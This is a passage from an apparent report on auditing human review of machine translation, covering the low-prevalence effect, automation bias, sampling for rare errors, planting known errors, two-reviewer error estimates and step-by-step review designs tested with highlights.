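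Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People demanded much more evidence before reporting a target, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings fell only slightly (0.13), and this change was not statistically significant. The true shift in how much evidence people demanded may be smaller than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

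The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which probably teaches people to expect none. Studies of road hazards and of blood cells found no reliable shift towards answering "absent" when people received no feedback. In some classification tasks, people even became more willing to report the rare category.

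Researchers still debate why people miss rare targets. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). If they are right, asking reviewers to report more doubtful cases would do little to catch errors in sentences they had not read attentively.

None of these experiments involved translation. Post-editors don't usually find out after each sentence whether they missed something, so the effect may be weaker for them than in many laboratory tasks. On the other hand, most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of images, and detached hallucinations can be far rarer than that. Checking the source would expose one, but reviewers may no longer check carefully after hundreds of accurate sentences.

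### Trust that errors fail to reduce

People also tend to rely more on a machine when they see it make fewer mistakes. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) describes an experiment by de Vries and colleagues (2003) in which people planned routes by hand or with an automatic planner and bet on the quality of the result. After practising both methods, they could choose which to use. When the planner made more errors, people rated it less trustworthy, bet less on it and chose it less often.

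This behaviour is sensible as long as people notice the errors. A post-editor who overlooks a fluent mistranslation has no reason to trust the system less, and may trust it more because it seems to have produced another good sentence.

In a face-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues (2016), people lost more trust when they had accepted a wrong suggestion than when they had rejected one. Martindale and Carpuat therefore expected a misleading translation to damage readers' trust more than a clumsy one, once readers learned what the source said.

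In one study, 89 people in the United States read five machine translations of news. After each one, they rated their trust in the system, saw a human translation and rated their trust again. They were split into three groups that differed only in the fourth translation, which was good, clumsy, or fluent but misleading. The clumsy one reduced average trust from 3.50 to 2.31, although trust recovered after the next good translation. The misleading one reduced it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Participants' trust in the misleading translation itself did not fall even after they saw the human version.

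If this result generalizes, showing people a correct translation is not enough to make them wary of fluent errors. But the pilot had only one example of each type, and the researchers did not check whether participants understood the human translation well enough to notice the contradiction. Of the participants shown the misleading translation, 57% already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with about a third in the other groups. The participants also had nothing at stake, and a professional who had to answer for the mistake might react quite differently.

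These experiments do not establish how much automation bias contributes to errors in post-editing. Picinini and Ueffing call every machine error that their post-editor accepted a "bias error", but a post-editor who did not know the right Portuguese term would have accepted the wrong one from a human translator too. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show reviewers the same errors in drafts labelled as human work and drafts labelled as machine work.

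### Expectations about where AI fails

Reviewers who cannot check everything equally carefully must choose where to look. They may assume that if a system handles a difficult passage well, it will also handle an easy one, as a person usually would. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

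For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. When estimates did change, they changed fairly predictably, but the inferences were sometimes wrong. People who saw Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it failed the arithmetic question. It also tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle, then failed another with almost the same wording.

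Vafa and colleagues then trained software to predict people's estimates and compared the predictions with the real performance of eight models. Their score for each question was:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the person's predicted confidence in the model, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who is 90% confident earns 0.9 if the model is right and 0.1α if it is wrong. The user relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), so a larger α represents a more cautious user. This threshold is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

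GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious. The evidence for GPT-4 ranking last at 99% is weak, because all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. It is safer to conclude that people's expectations were a poor guide to all of these models, which are now old.

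*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises work by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), who also found that people apply human ideas of difficulty to language models, even where those ideas do not fit. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated, and continued to expect this after seeing contrary evidence. They also overestimated the system's performance relative to their own.

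Such expectations are sometimes right, as Arthur's results with short stories showed. In Yamada's text, too, a reviewer who concentrated on the longest sentences would have checked the one about NeXT, which contained the error, although most students who read that sentence still missed it.

The assumption is riskier when reviewers use it to skip easy passages. GPT-5.4 mistranslated "pigs" and "ducks" as "sheep" and "donkeys", an error few would expect from a system that can translate medical text from Oromo.

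## Auditing a review: measuring the errors and planting known ones

It is hard to tell from a finished translation what its reviewer missed. If the reviewer changed almost nothing, the draft may have been good or the reviewer may have been inattentive. To find out which, an auditor can annotate a sample of drafts to learn what errors they contain and plant known errors to measure what share reviewers catch. The auditor can also compare the drafts' errors with those of human translators, and use the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors remain.

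### Choosing a sample

The sample should come from uncorrected drafts. A random sample shows how common each error is, but if errors are rare, annotators spend most of their time on good sentences. A sample of suspicious segments, like the one Guerreiro and colleagues used to study hallucinations, contains more errors but exaggerates how common they are.

An auditor therefore needs both kinds of segment and must keep the two counts separate. Segments likely to contain errors include those whose translation is much longer or shorter than the source, those with misspellings or unusual capitals, and those with poor automatic quality scores. The numbers below are invented.

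| Segments | In the batch | Checked | With a serious error | Estimated errors in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2,000 | 500 | 40 | 160 |
| All others | 98,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 196 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,500 | 42 | 356 |

The estimated error rate is 356 in 100,000, or 0.36%. Dividing the 42 errors by the 1,500 segments checked would give 2.8%, nearly eight times too high. An estimated 196 of the 356 errors are in segments that looked fine, so a review of only the suspicious ones would miss more than half of the errors. The figure of 196 is very rough, though, because it is based on only 2 errors found in 1,000 segments. The true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 700.

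### Annotating machine and human work

The annotators should know both languages and the subject, and should compare every segment with its source. MQM categories cover most errors, but annotators also need an open category where they can describe an error. Otherwise they will put new kinds of error under old labels, as happened with "mistranslation" in the Croatian study. It also helps to have someone first read the translation without the source and mark whatever looks wrong. The errors this person doesn't mark are the ones a reviewer can find only by comparing the texts.

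Annotators also need written definitions of severity. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI systems that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. When two language models graded the importance of each fact without written criteria, their agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, two models reached 0.66, although the models and the facts also differed between the two tests. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which changing the criteria cut the measured hallucination rate in the same 100 notes from 35.2% to 9.1%. An auditor who changes the instructions between two audits could easily mistake the effect for a change in the software.

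The same annotators should also mark errors in human translations of some of the same texts, without knowing who or what produced each translation. Otherwise the auditor may blame the machine for errors that people make just as often, perhaps because the source is ambiguous. Human work can be worse than its users assume. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers use as a standard of correctness. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Language models did the checking and clinicians confirmed only a small part of it, so the true figures may be lower. Still, scoring AI notes against these human ones would have penalised the AI for some things it got right.

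### How many segments to check

Suppose each segment has probability p of containing a certain error. The chance that a random sample of n segments contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, this must fall to 5%, which gives:

n ≈ 3 / p

A reviewer therefore needs a sample of 300 segments to check for an error that occurs in 1% of segments, and about 3,000 for one that occurs once in 1,000. The minimum hallucination rate in Guerreiro and colleagues' data is one in 4,400, which requires a sample of about 13,000.

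The same calculation can be reversed to put an upper limit on an error rate. If annotators find no errors of a certain type in n random segments, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this to client briefs that a language model drafted. The model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%.

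*Counting the Bandages* also recommends about 3/q checks with no errors found before declaring that a task needs no review, where q is the error rate below which skipping the review would be acceptable. A hospital that would accept one dangerous error in 10,000 segments would have to check about 30,000 and find none. Few organisations can pay experts to annotate that much text, so sampling alone will rarely justify dropping the review of high-risk documents.

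These sample sizes assume that annotators notice every error. If they notice 80%, the sample of 3,000 has to grow to 3,750. The formula also assumes that the segments are independent. The 140 briefs drew on only 20 sets of source documents, so *Counting the Bandages* calls its own bound generous. Similarly, 3,000 segments from one manual are weaker evidence about a translation system than 3,000 from a hundred different documents.

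A real audit is usually much smaller. In the two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them. They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. If the 356 notes were a random sample and an error appeared in none of them, it could still occur in up to 0.84% of all the notes, or about 64 of the 7,545.

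Measuring how often an error occurs takes a larger sample than finding one example of it. If 6 of 300 random segments contain a fluent addition, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%. An auditor who wants to know whether additions have doubled since last year would need a much larger sample.

### Comparing the two profiles

The simplest way to compare the machine with human translators is to count each type of error, such as additions, omissions or wrong terms, per 1,000 segments. Comparing each type's share of all errors can mislead, because the share can rise while the number of errors falls, as happened with accuracy errors in the Croatian study.

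Counts by type do not show whether people and machines go wrong in the same places. For that, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. Two producers handle the same items, and the auditor records only whether each was right or wrong on each item. Their observed agreement is the share of items on which both were right or both were wrong. Two accurate producers will agree often by chance alone, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated producers with the same accuracy:

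κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two translators each get 100 of 1,000 segments wrong, and 50 of those segments are the same for both. Both are right on 850 segments, so the observed agreement is (850 + 50) / 1,000, or 0.90. The agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. κ would be 0 if they shared only 10 errors, the number expected by chance, and 1 if they shared all 100.

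Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain κ more intuitively as a rate of copying. Suppose one producer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some randomly chosen items and works independently on the rest. If both are equally accurate, κ is the share of items copied. The two translators in the example behave as if one had copied the other on 44% of the items.

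Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on image recognition. People and neural networks identified objects in 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and a standard network, so the networks' mistakes were almost independent of human ones. Between two networks of different design, κ was 0.71. This is some of the clearest evidence that machine errors occur in different places from human errors, but it comes from old vision systems and deliberately strange pictures. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later, larger experiment and found that people still agreed more with one another than with the models, although many of the differences among the models could have been due to chance.

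Klein and colleagues recommend calculating κ from at least 1,000 items, with accuracy ideally around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also advise calculating an interval for κ by repeatedly drawing items at random from the results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time. For the two translators above, the interval is about 0.35 to 0.54. Professional translators may get far more than 90% of ordinary segments right, so an auditor may have to choose difficult texts or count minor errors too.

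Unequal accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose the human translator gets 98% of the 1,000 segments right and the machine 90%. Even if the machine also fails on every segment the human gets wrong, κ is only 0.31. A low score between a good translator and a weaker system may therefore reflect the gap in quality more than where the errors fall. κ also doesn't account for the kind of error, since two producers can fail on the same sentence for different reasons.

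Reviewers have reason to concentrate on passages that people find hard if κ between the machine and human translators is high, but they should spread their attention more evenly if it is near zero. Having the reviewers translate a sample themselves and comparing their errors with the machine's may be even more useful. A high κ in that comparison would be a sign that the reviewers share the machine's weaknesses, as Yamada's students apparently did with "turned to".

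### Planting errors

An auditor can measure the detection rate for common errors without planting any. Experts mark the errors in a draft, the usual reviewer corrects an unmarked copy, and the auditor counts how many of the marked errors remain. Rare errors do not occur often enough for this, so the auditor has to insert them, as the QE4PE study of post-editors did with 13 errors.

A planted-error test could go as follows:

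1. Start with a machine translation that experts have compared with its source and corrected.
2. Insert one error per chosen segment, with at least 20 different errors of each type that matters. Suitable types include short additions, missing clauses, dropped negations, changed numbers and detached sentences. Some misspellings are useful for comparison.
3. Put errors in easy passages as well as hard ones, and leave most segments correct.
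4. Have a second expert confirm that each insertion is an error and that the segment still reads naturally.
5. Give the text to reviewers with their normal instructions, tools, deadline and pay.
6. For each type, divide the number of errors corrected by the number planted. Also count how often reviewers changed correct text for the worse.

The fourth step matters most for omissions, because removing a phrase does not always remove the information. If the information is still there, a reviewer who reports no omission has not made a mistake. Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a clinical note 126 times, and only 71 of the results passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still present elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

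Counting needless changes matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch every planted error. One automatic checker that Fox and colleagues tested would have flagged 98.7% of the correct notes if it had flagged every note in which it found something missing.

A small test gives an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 planted additions, the rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If they catch 80 of 200, the interval narrows to between 33% and 47%. These are Wilson intervals, which *HUME* (2025) recommends for small samples because simpler formulas can give an interval of zero width when the answers are all right or all wrong. With the Wilson interval, even a reviewer who catches all 20 could have a true detection rate as low as 84%.

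The auditor can now put numbers into the calculation given at the start. If annotation found 20 fluent additions per 10,000 segments and reviewers catch 40% of them, they will miss about 12. Uncertainty in the detection rate alone means the number missed could be anywhere from 8 to 16.

### Medical messages, mammograms and airport baggage

Planted errors have exposed weak reviews in medicine. In a simulation reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth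 treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and Fox and colleagues report roughly the same rate for omissions and factual errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of them agreed afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy.

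Most physicians missed the misspelled drug name, although it was on the screen in front of them. This counts somewhat against the view that reviewers mainly miss errors that don't show on the surface. They may have missed it because a drug name that is one letter off can still look like a drug name, but inattention seems at least as likely.

The result shows that a review by qualified people can miss most of the serious errors. It doesn't give a reliable detection rate for any type of error, because all 20 physicians judged the same four errors. The physicians also didn't edit replies with the same mistakes from a human colleague, so we can't tell whether they missed errors because they trusted the AI or because they were rushing. The detection rate could be higher in daily work, where real patients are at risk. It could also be lower, because 22% of the test drafts contained a serious error,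 and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. To build trust, they made the first 10 suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

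A translation audit can borrow two features of this design. It can start with a run of good segments, since reviewers normally come across an error after many correct sentences. It can also compare each reviewer's work on faulty and correct drafts, which separates the effect of a faulty draft from the reviewer's general skill.

Airports continuously test baggage screeners with planted threats. Software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this makes threats less rare for screeners and gives them feedback on their performance, which they almost never get from real threats. Managers also use the share of fake threats each screener detects to find weak performers.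 Under European Union rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

### Are the planted errors realistic?

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fake threats. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 images of fake threats, and based on their ratings, 34% were classed as unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through a shoe or float at an odd angle. Others, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, were where no attacker would put them. Of the images that showed loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those that showed a bag.

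Unrealistic threats should generally be easier to spot, so Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate for fake threats probably overstates the rate for real ones. They still consider the fake-threat rate useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on fake threats also do better in a certification test. In translation, a planted-error test will likewise usually be better for checking whether reviewers catch more omissions than additions, or whether a new procedure helps, than for measuring the exact share of real errors they catch.

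Planted errors in text can leave traces too. In *Counting the Bandages*, a language model reviewed client briefs containing wrong figures. It caught 89% of the errors in which the wrong figure belonged to another company, compared with 44% to 67% of the other kinds. The swap had left the same number in the brief twice, which exposed the error. In a translation, an inserted phrase may not fit the system's usual style, or a changed date may contradict the next paragraph. Detectors trained on artificial errors have a similar weakness.

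The best errors to plant are probably real ones. During annotation, the auditor collects mistakes the system has made and later inserts them into corrected text of the same kind. For example, if the system added "breathtaking" to a description of a sea view, the auditor can reuse that error unchanged to test whether reviewers notice fluent additions. If there are too few real examples, the auditor can write similar ones.

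Auditors can also check whether the planted errors are too easy to catch by comparing detection rates for natural and planted errors of the same type in the same texts. If reviewers catch 80% of planted mistranslations but only 55% of natural ones, the rates for other planted types are probably too high as well. *Counting the Bandages* planned such a comparison but could not make it because the drafting model made no natural errors.

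### Consent and removal

Planting errors involves some deception, since reviewers must not know where the errors are. The company can still tell them that it runs such tests, how often, and what it does with the results. Telling them may make them more careful, in which case an occasional test measures them at their best. If the tests are frequent, as at airports, the extra care may be part of the benefit.

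Managers should be wary of using small tests to judge individuals. If one translator catches 8 of 20 errors and another catches 12, the 95% confidence intervals for their catch rates are 22% to 61% and 39% to 78%, which overlap so much that the difference may be luck. Telling translators which errors they missed is easier to defend than scoring them, and more useful to them. Freelancers paid by the word should receive their normal rate for test material.

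A planted error stays in the file until someone removes it, unlike a fake gun that exists only in the X-ray image of a suitcase. The errors that most need removing are the ones the reviewer missed. The safest approach is to plant errors only in copies of finished jobs, which no client will receive. This suits patient instructions, contracts and any other text in which a forgotten error could do harm.

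An auditor who plants errors in live work should log the original wording of every altered segment. After the review, software can restore that wording, and a second person can check the file against the log before delivery. Both steps must also happen before the text enters a translation memory (the database from which translators reuse earlier sentences) or a training dataset, because a planted error in either could reappear in other documents long after the audit.

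### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Planted errors show how well reviewers detect the types that the auditor thought of. To estimate the total number of errors in a text, including unexpected ones, the auditor can give two reviewers separate copies of the same draft. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) credits the mathematician George Pólya with the method. If one reviewer finds a errors, the other finds b, and c of them are the same, then:

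total errors ≈ a × b / c

Suppose Anna finds 20 errors, Ben finds 16, and 10 are on both lists. Ben found 10 of Anna's 20, which suggests that he catches half of all errors. If his 16 are half, the total is 32. Together they found 26 different errors, so about 6 remain. Biologists estimate wild animal populations the same way, by marking some animals, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies the method to two researchers searching for papers to include in a literature survey.

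The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 8 shared errors instead of 10, the estimate would be 40, and with 12 it would be about 27. The auditor should also confirm that every item on the lists is an error. If 4 of Anna's 20 findings were only matters of taste that Ben had ignored, the estimate would drop from 32 to about 26.

The formula requires the reviewers to work independently. Usually, a reviser receives text that a post-editor has already corrected, so their lists of errors cannot overlap and the formula does not apply. If Anna and Ben have the same training and look for the same things, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if they divide the work, with Anna concentrating on terminology and Ben on numbers, because their lists will then overlap too little.

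A more serious problem is that the formula assumes all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the draft also contains 15 detached or invented sentences, and that Anna and Ben both read only the translation and find them believable. Their lists would still have 20 and 16 errors with 10 in common, so the estimate would still be 32, although the true total would be 47. The estimate would be the same however many such sentences there were, because errors that neither reviewer can see don't affect the calculation.

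The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to find than others. For example, a larger text might contain 200 visible errors, of which each reviewer catches 90%, and 200 errors of meaning, of which each catches 20%.

| Invented example | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 180 | 180 | 162 | 200 | 200 |
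| Errors of meaning | 40 | 40 | 8 | 200 | 200 |
| All errors in one calculation | 220 | 220 | 170 | 285 | 400 |

The reviewers found 270 different errors between them. The combined calculation suggests that about 15 remain, but the real number is 130. Both reviewers caught many of the same visible errors, and the calculation assumes they were just as thorough with errors of meaning. Estimating each type separately solves the problem here, but only because the errors within each type are equally hard to find. Real errors of meaning vary in how hard they are to find, from an odd verb to a plausible invention.

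Software inspectors have met the same difficulty and developed more elaborate models. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists models that allow for differences between testers, between bugs, or both. These models need more data, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says suitable estimates require at least four inspectors. Hardly any translation budget covers four independent reviews of one text, except perhaps for an occasional audit. No model can count errors that none of the inspectors can see.

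An experiment shows that AI reviewers can all miss the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the papers. The total was known because the errors were planted. The overlap between the systems' lists would not reliably have revealed that these seven existed. The experiment did not measure false alarms, and its mix of errors may differ from the mix in real papers.

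The two methods therefore work best on the same text. The auditor plants errors of each type, gives copies to two reviewers and removes the planted errors from their lists before applying the formula. If both reviewers missed most of the planted additions, the estimate for natural additions is not reliable, however much their lists overlap. It is safest to treat the two-reviewer result as a minimum.

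### When to repeat an audit

An audit describes one system, one kind of text and one group of reviewers. When one of these changes, only some of the measurements go out of date.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, version, prompt or settings | Sampling and annotation; planted errors if new types appear |
| New language pair | The whole audit |
| New subject or kind of text | Sampling and annotation; planted errors if reviewers lack the subject knowledge |
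| New reviewers, tools, instructions or deadlines | Planted errors |
| A reader reports a serious error of a type the audit missed | Planted errors of that type; a search for others like it |

A new subject or language can make earlier audit results useless. Müller and colleagues' neural system translated non-medical texts far worse than medical ones. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, an audit of the Hindi translations would not have revealed the problems in the Dinka ones.

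Relying on an old audit can be worse than having none, because reviewers may check less. In one test in *Counting the Bandages*, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but the reviewer, a language model, was told the rate was 3%. It looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was told the true rate, it looked something up every time and no wrong figure got through. The instructions stated what each check cost, so people might respond less mechanically. But a company that tells its post-editors the error rate is low should make sure this is still true.

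The provider of an online translation system can update it at any time without notice. A company can keep a fixed set of a few hundred source segments, translate them again every month and compare the results. A sudden increase in differences is a reason to annotate new output, although some systems vary from run to run even without an update. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on the use of AI to write and test software, recommends periodically measuring how well reviewers detect planted faults. It also suggests comparing reviewers' override rate with the machine's known error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not really reviewing its output.

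The repeat audit can start with a small sample. Suppose the last audit found fluent additions in 1% of segments. A new random sample of 300 should then contain about 3. If the rate has not changed, a sample would contain 8 or more only about 1% of the time, so a count that high would justify a full audit. A count of 3 would not rule out an increase, because a system that now makes twice as many additions would still produce 3 or fewer in about 15% of such samples.

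## Redesigning the human check

An audit may show that reviewers reliably fix clumsy sentences but miss additions, omissions and changed facts. The review can then be split into steps, each aimed at particular errors, because asking reviewers to be more careful doesn't tell them what to do differently. The steps below are for a reviewer who reads both languages.

| Step | Errors it targets | Cost | Evidence |
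|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read each source sentence before its translation | Detached sentences, believable misreadings | One reading of the source | Tested, with mixed results |
| 2. Trace every statement in the translation back to the source | Additions, mistranslations, detached sentences | A slow comparison | Comparison tested in general, but not this direction |
| 3. Trace every statement in the source forward to the translation | Omissions | A second comparison, probably faster | Indirect |
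| 4. Check names, numbers and negations separately | Small changes that alter or reverse a fact | A quick scan of both texts | Only argued |
| 5. Read the translation alone for style | Awkward wording, inconsistent terms | One reading of the translation | Weak |

Researchers have tested some of these ideas separately, but apparently not the whole sequence.

### Evidence for the steps

The best-supported idea is to have reviewers compare the translation with the source. *Empirical studies of revision* (Mossop, 2007) describes an experiment in which 14 professional translators revised texts with and without the source. Those working from English into French missed 890 needed corrections without the source and 727 with it. The paper also describes an older study of machine translation in which students working without the source fixed almost 80% of the errors. The errors they left were typically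 those that would seriously mislead a reader.

The evidence does not clearly support asking reviewers to read the source before the translation. The argument for that order is that a fluent translation can influence how a reviewer then understands the source. But in Ipsen and Dam's small experiment, the four revisers who started with the source found 38% to 47% of all errors, while the five who started with the translation found 49% to 80%. The difference extended beyond style to the eight errors of accuracy and completeness, of which the source-first revisers found two or three each and the others found three to seven.

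*Source or target first?*, an experiment with translation students who were post-editing, found that whether they read the source or the translation first made no difference to the time they took or the share of errors they corrected. But students who were free to choose tended to work almost entirely from the translation. The best reason for the first step is therefore that it makes reviewers read the source. A team whose reviewers already read it consistently could start with the translation instead.

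Steps 2 and 3 take the reviewer through the same text twice because even experts can miss many errors the first time. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in news translations and later go over their own marks. On the second pass, the translators added errors equal to 30% of the number they had first marked for Chinese to English, and 41% for English to German. Some additions may have been matters of taste, but agreement between separate groups of annotators also rose, which suggests that many were real errors. The translators received no new instructions for the second pass, so the experiment does not show that changing direction helps.

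The three best revisers in Ipsen and Dam's experiment all finished by reading the translation alone, but so did one of the two worst. The main argument for leaving style until the end is that a reviewer who polishes a sentence first may spend time on a phrase that they later have to remove.

### The steps on a short passage

Take this invented German passage from a patient leaflet: *Die WHO empfiehlt, das Medikament nicht länger als fünf Tage einzunehmen. Bei Fieber über 39 Grad rufen Sie Ihren Arzt an.* Literally, it means "The WHO recommends taking the medicine for no longer than five days. For a fever above 39 degrees, call your doctor." The machine produces:

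"The World Health Organization recommends taking the medicine with food for no more than five days. Call your doctor if you have a fever."

Nothing in the English looks wrong. After reading the German, the reviewer traces each part of the translation back to it.

| Translation | Basis in the source | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The World Health Organization | *Die WHO* | Keep, as a legitimate explicitation |
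| recommends taking the medicine | *empfiehlt, das Medikament … einzunehmen* | Keep |
| with food | None | Delete |
| for no more than five days | *nicht länger als fünf Tage* | Keep |
| Call your doctor if you have a fever | *Bei Fieber … rufen Sie Ihren Arzt an* | Keep for now |

"With food" is common advice, so it is easy to accept, but some medicines work properly only on an empty stomach. The last row shows why checking in only one direction is not enough. Everything in the English sentence has a basis in the German, so it passes the backward check. The reviewer finds that *über 39 Grad* has no English counterpart only when tracing the German forward.

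The separate number check would catch the same omission, because the German has two numbers and the English has one. It would also confirm that "no more than" keeps the negation in *nicht länger als*. In the final reading, the reviewer might add "about 102 Fahrenheit" for American patients, another addition the source supports.

### Highlighting likely errors

Tracing every statement takes time, so some translation tools highlight words that are likely to be wrong. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlights help professional translators. They used biomedical abstracts and social media posts that a neural system had translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Of the 42 translators they recruited, six first edited the texts to supply human highlights, 24 did the post-editing that the study compared, and 12 judged the results.

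Each of the 24 post-editors worked under one of four conditions, with three people per condition in each language:

- no highlights;
- human highlights, on words that at least two of the three earlier editors had changed;
- highlights from XCOMET, a quality estimation model trained on human error annotations;
- highlights on words about which the translation system itself was uncertain.

No kind of highlight made people consistently faster, and differences between individuals mattered more. Sarti and colleagues also compared people's work with highlights to their own later work without them. On biomedical texts, two thirds of people were slower with highlights, some taking twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster, by up to three times. The researchers suspect that highlights in medical text led people to check terminology, while style problems in posts were quick to fix.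 They also report that highlights sped up the Italian group, although the coefficients in their statistical model seem to indicate the opposite.

The effect on quality was just as uneven. Annotators marked the errors in 148 segments before and after editing. The counts below are averages over the three post-editors in each group.

| Version | Italian, major | Italian, minor | Dutch, major | Dutch, minor |
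|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited, no highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Edited, human highlights | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |
| Edited, XCOMET highlights | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
| Edited, uncertainty highlights | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |

Human highlights gave by far the best result in Italian, but editors working in Dutch left more major errors with them than with no highlights. No kind of highlight reduced major errors in both languages. Each group had only three people, so one careful or careless editor could account for much of these differences.

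Highlights helped most clearly with the 13 critical errors that the researchers had planted in each language. Post-editors corrected 44% of these errors without highlights, 63% with human highlights, and 60% with each kind of automatic highlight. Results varied widely from one error to another. The table shows how many of the six post-editors corrected each one.

| Planted error | No highlights | Human | XCOMET | Uncertainty |
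|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Removed negation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Swapped numbers | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong acronym | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Everyone without highlights corrected the addition. XCOMET did not highlight it in either language, and half the people who relied on XCOMET left it in. One error and six people are weak evidence, but the result fits the worry that highlights draw attention away from the rest of the text. Most professionals also missed errors in numbers and acronyms during an ordinary edit, which supports checking such details separately.

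### Why human highlights did not help more

Highlights based on what experts changed should be close to the best that software could offer. Editors who used them still left more than a third of the planted errors uncorrected, partly because the highlights can mark only what earlier editors noticed, which was about 65% of those errors. If two of three earlier editors overlook a wrong acronym, the next editor gets no warning about it.

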